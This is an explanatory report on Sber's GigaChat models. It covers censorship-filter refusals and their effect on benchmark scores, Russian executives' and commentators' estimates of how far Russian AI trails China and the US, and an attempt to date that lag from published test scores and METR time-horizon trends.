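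Many of GigaChat's refusals were canned, with exactly the same text returned for different people. This suggests that a filter had replaced the model's answer, which fits Mironenko's account. In an informal test reported in *iva's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, iva put 21 politically sensitive questions to a preview of GigaChat 3, using the published weights instead of Sber's service. The model refused three in Russian and two in English. The sample is tiny, and Sber may have trained this newer model to be less cautious, but the result makes it more plausible that the filter produces many of GigaChat's refusals.

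How much this costs GigaChat depends on the scoring:

- On a test with an answer key, a refusal normally earns nothing. A model that would get 80% right but refuses one question in 20 scores 76%.
- In an arena, most voters will presumably pick the chatbot that answered.
- In POLLUX, the researchers threw out marked items if even one expert had flagged a critical fault, and one such fault was a missing answer because of censorship. Refusals therefore did not pull down a model's average.

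POLLUX tested the same build of MAX that the Ghent researchers studied. MAX's near-tie with GPT-4o therefore applies only when GigaChat does not refuse to answer. A Russian who often asks about politics would have a worse experience than the POLLUX scores indicate.

Refusals probably do not explain GPT-4's lead in the HSE study. If GigaChat Pro had matched GPT-4's 46% accuracy on the questions it answered, it would have had to refuse about 17% of all the questions to score roughly 38% (46% × 0.83). That seems far too many for questions on economics, law and teaching. Most benchmarks would miss refusals, because their pronoun puzzles and arithmetic problems do not involve the subjects that Sber filters.

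### GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4

There appear to be no independent tests of GigaChat 3.5 or GigaChat 4 as of early December 2026. This is unsurprising for GigaChat 4, whose launch Sergeeva reported only on 26 November. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has been out for longer and anyone can download it, but its model card lists 432 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 432 gigabytes of memory, so a tester needs a server with several high-end AI chips.

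HSE's preliminary test of GigaChat MAX, from late 2024, seems to be the most recent outside comparison with an OpenAI model that specifies both models' versions. GigaChat was still in its first generation then.

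## How far behind Russia says it is

Sber's executives are more modest about Russian AI in speeches and interviews than the company is in its launch announcements. In 2026 they most often said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and the head of Sber's generative AI work said Russian models were about a year behind the best American ones. Outsiders were more pessimistic, but most didn't estimate the gap in months.

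| Date | Speaker | Estimate | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2026 | Herman Gref, Sber | Six to eight months behind China | "Not critical", and shrinking |
| 28 July 2026 | Aleksei Kiselev, economist | Russia is not a contender | No change without political reform |
| 23 September 2026 | Herman Gref, Sber | About six months behind China | Likely to persist |
| 29 September 2026 | Alexander Krainov, Yandex | No figure | Growing, for lack of computing power |
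| 9 October 2026 | Anton Frolov, Sber | Six months behind China, about 12 behind the best American models | "Not fatal" |
| 29 October 2026 | Dmitry Solntsev, head of Sber's Siberian bank | One month behind DeepSeek | Down from a year |
| Undated | Valery Babushkin, author of a book on machine learning | "A generation and a half" behind | Getting worse |

Gref gave his June estimate in a speech at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, quoted on CEOInterviews' *Herman Gref on AI development gap*. He also placed Russia among the top five countries in AI, and BFM.ru's *Греф* (2026) reported that he said the gap with the leaders was shrinking. His September figure was slightly better, but he was more pessimistic about the future, telling a Sber technology conference, "I am afraid this lag will persist", according to the radio station Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании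 российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*.

On both occasions Gref put China about half a year behind the United States. Adding the two gaps puts Russia 12 to 14 months behind the United States on his June figures and about 12 months behind on his September ones. Frolov gave nearly the same answer two weeks later in an interview reported by Фещук (2026) in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*.

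Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko was more optimistic. The day after Gref's September speech, Ведомости's *Григоренко* (2026) reported his view that Russian models compete with foreign ones and surpass them in some areas. He and Gref could both be right, since a model can be behind overall and still lead in one area, such as Russian dialogue.

### Computing power and other reasons

Gref blames the gap on a shortage of computing power. Developers cannot know in advance which design, settings or training method will work best, so they run many experiments, each of which ties up expensive chips. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments in the same period. In Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026), Gref calls the number of experiments one of the main factors in AI progress and says Russian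 developers match the Chinese in other respects.

Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, made a similar point about chips at an information security summit on 29 September, saying that unequal access to computing power would make Russia fall behind. According to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям* (2026), participants accepted that the gap already existed and expected it to widen.

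Mironenko said the shortage arose because Russian companies had not stocked up on advanced chips before the war in Ukraine made them hard to buy. Each chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, importing it through unofficial channels adds to the price, and Russian developers could not rent the hardware at home. Antipov (2026) reported in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that Sber's suggested set-up for GigaChat 4 uses 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At Mironenko's prices, those chips would cost $480,000 to $640,000 before the import markup, which pays for running one copy of a finished model, while training and experiments need far more.

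Others doubt that chips alone explain the gap. Babushkin expected it to grow because high interest rates make large investments expensive. Mironenko's sources described experienced developers leaving Yandex for jobs abroad, some at OpenAI. Those departures are hard to reconcile with Gref's view that Russia is equal in everything except computing power.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Kiselev (2026) argues that Russia's weak property rights and the concentration of power in a small circle lead to technological stagnation, and that sanctions and emigration have made things worse. If he is right, more chips would help Sber much less than Gref thinks.

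Most of Kiselev's evidence concerns the Russian economy in general, such as his point that research spending has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. It is little help in judging how far behind GigaChat is. His argument also doesn't fit China well, since a small circle holds power there too, yet the country produced DeepSeek, which he himself credits with transforming the global economy. Computing power seems to explain the gap with China better, and emigration probably adds to it.

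### Does the lag matter?

Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Russia's presidential administration, responded to Gref at the September conference. He argued that making models bigger and better runs into limits, so how people use them and build them into real work increasingly matters. Life.ru's *Греф* (2026) adds that Oreshkin considered the user's qualities and preparation more important than differences between models.

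This is reasonable when both models can do the job. A bank that has connected a decent model to its records will get more from it than a bank that has bought a better one but uses it only through a chat window. But better deployment would not make up for a gap as large as the one between Sber's own models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Sber reported 30.30% for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and 71.26% for GigaChat 4.

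Frolov answered that being behind saves money, because the leaders pay for the experiments that fail and those who follow can go straight to what worked. For example, Antipov reports that GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method Sber did not have to invent. It picks out the most relevant parts of a long text at each step instead of going over all of it.

Frolov estimated the saving at a hundredfold, which can't be checked without budgets. Following the leaders also works only while they publish their methods. DeepSeek publishes much more about its designs than the top American companies do, so Sber may find it easier to stay six months behind China than twelve months behind the United States.

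He also said that Sber had no need to beat anyone "in a vacuum" and should concentrate on Russian business and regulation and on the country's languages, including the smaller ones. That is a sensible plan for a Russian bank, though a more modest aim than matching the world's best models.

### Why the numbers differ

Frolov's two figures differ because they measure the lag behind different countries, but that doesn't explain why Solntsev said one month only five weeks after Gref had said six months. Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026) quotes Solntsev comparing GigaChat with "the latest version" of DeepSeek, without naming a test or a version of GigaChat.

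He may have been thinking of a model Sber had not yet released. GigaChat 4 came out on 26 November, four weeks after he spoke, so "a month behind" could have meant that Sber would catch up with DeepSeek in a month. Gref and Frolov may have been counting only models already available to the public. Developers usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released, so comparing one company's internal model with another's released one makes the gap look smaller.

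Solntsev could also have picked a favourable test. Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* separately compares base models, which have not had the final training that turns them into assistants. In that comparison, GigaChat averages 71.9 on coding tests, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer and smaller model than DeepSeek V3.2, averages 67.1. The finished GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is only about level with the older V3.2, but someone who saw only the base-model coding scores would conclude that Sber had overtaken DeepSeek.

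His starting point is also odd. DeepSeek had not released any models when GigaChat launched in April 2023, so GigaChat cannot have been a year behind it then. He must have meant a later date or a different rival.

Babushkin's estimate is hard to compare with any of these because a generation has no fixed length. A generation and a half is 18 months if a new generation arrives every year, but nine months if one arrives every six months.

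The estimate also depends on when it is made, because the lag grows until the next release and is shortest on launch day. Sber launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*), so the model was more than two months old when Gref spoke in September.

The speakers also have something to gain from saying the lag is six months. Sber sells GigaChat and does not want customers to think it is hopelessly behind, but it also needs chips and money, and a gap caused by a shortage of computing power is a good argument for both. These motives don't make the estimate wrong, but they are a reason to look for a check that does not rely on anyone's impression.

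### Dating the lag from test scores

One such check uses published scores. It counts the months between the release of a GigaChat model and the release of the first leading foreign model to get about the same score on the same test.

| GigaChat model | Test and score | Foreign model with about the same score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 2 MAX, March 2025 | MMLU in English, 86% | GPT-4, March 2023 | 24 months |
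| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, July 2026 | Average of 15 tests chosen by Sber, 60.1 | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 (61.0) | 7 months |
| GigaChat 4, November 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, 80.89% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (80.9%) | 12 months |

The results for 2026 fit the executives' estimates well. The seven-month lag behind DeepSeek is within the range Gref gave in June, and the twelve-month lag behind Claude matches Frolov's estimate for the best American models. A 2025 community article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, described Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model to pass 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so no earlier model is likely to make the twelve-month lag longer.

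The two scores come from different tests, so they don't show that Sber halved its lag behind the Americans between March 2025 and November 2026. MMLU also probably exaggerates the gap. Once leading models score close to the maximum, a long period of progress may add only a few points, so a slightly worse model can appear to be years behind.

GigaChat 4's results also vary widely between tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 it beats DeepSeek 4.1, which scores 61.80%, and nearly ties with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, at 71.67%. The French model Mistral 4 Large is ahead of all three with 77.78%. But on HLE, DeepSeek 4.1 scores almost twice as high as GigaChat 4. GigaChat 4 therefore trails DeepSeek 4.1 by a wide margin in expert knowledge but not in command-line work, and any single estimate of how many months Russia is behind China has to average over differences like these.

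In Russian dialogue, GigaChat 4 does not lag behind the open models that Sber tested. Сергеева reported that it beat GLM-5.3 by 13 points. Sber did not include the best closed American models in the comparison, and they may have reached the same score earlier.

Another weakness of the method is that developers ran most of these tests themselves, and the set-up can change a score a lot. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scores 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified in its model card but 64.70% in Sber's later report on GigaChat 4. That 22-point difference is larger than GigaChat 4's 16-point improvement over 3.5 Ultra in the later report. A different set-up could therefore easily move the twelve-month estimate by several months.

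Chance matters less, but it could still shift a score of about 81% by three points in either direction, because SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems.

The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a model trained in 2026 has had more opportunity to see the solutions than one trained in 2025. That advantage would make the real lag longer than twelve months. The method also measures only how long ago someone else reached a given level, not how long Sber will need to reach the level of today's best models.

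### What six months is worth

Even if Gref is right that the gap will stay at about six months, Russian models could fall further behind in what they can do if the leading models start to improve faster.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete. A model has a "time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace the ratio between a leader and a follower is:

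- six months behind: 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2
- twelve months behind: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. A model six months behind on the same curve would manage about eight and a half hours, and one twelve months behind less than three. When the best models managed three hours, a six-month lag was a gap of about two hours. The same lag is now a gap of more than 18 hours, so the leader can do more work that the trailing model can't, even though the ratio between them hasn't changed. These figures illustrate what a lag in months can mean and are not measurements of GigaChat.

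The ratio also grows if progress speeds up. At half the current pace, with a doubling every 7.2 months, a six-month lag would be a factor of only 1.8. Gref said in November that AI progress had accelerated two to three times in 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). By his account, being six months behind now means missing as much progress as being 12 to 18 months behind did before.

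The lag in months could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research. A developer whose own models are a year behind would get less of this help and would also have fewer chips for experiments.

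The factors of three and ten depend only on the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time under several assumptions and found that it changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in the doubling time would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6.

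Ordinary work may not follow the same curve. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that real tasks were far messier, and that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. For a Russian company using GigaChat on such tasks, a six-month lag would probably mean a gap in task length of less than a factor of three.
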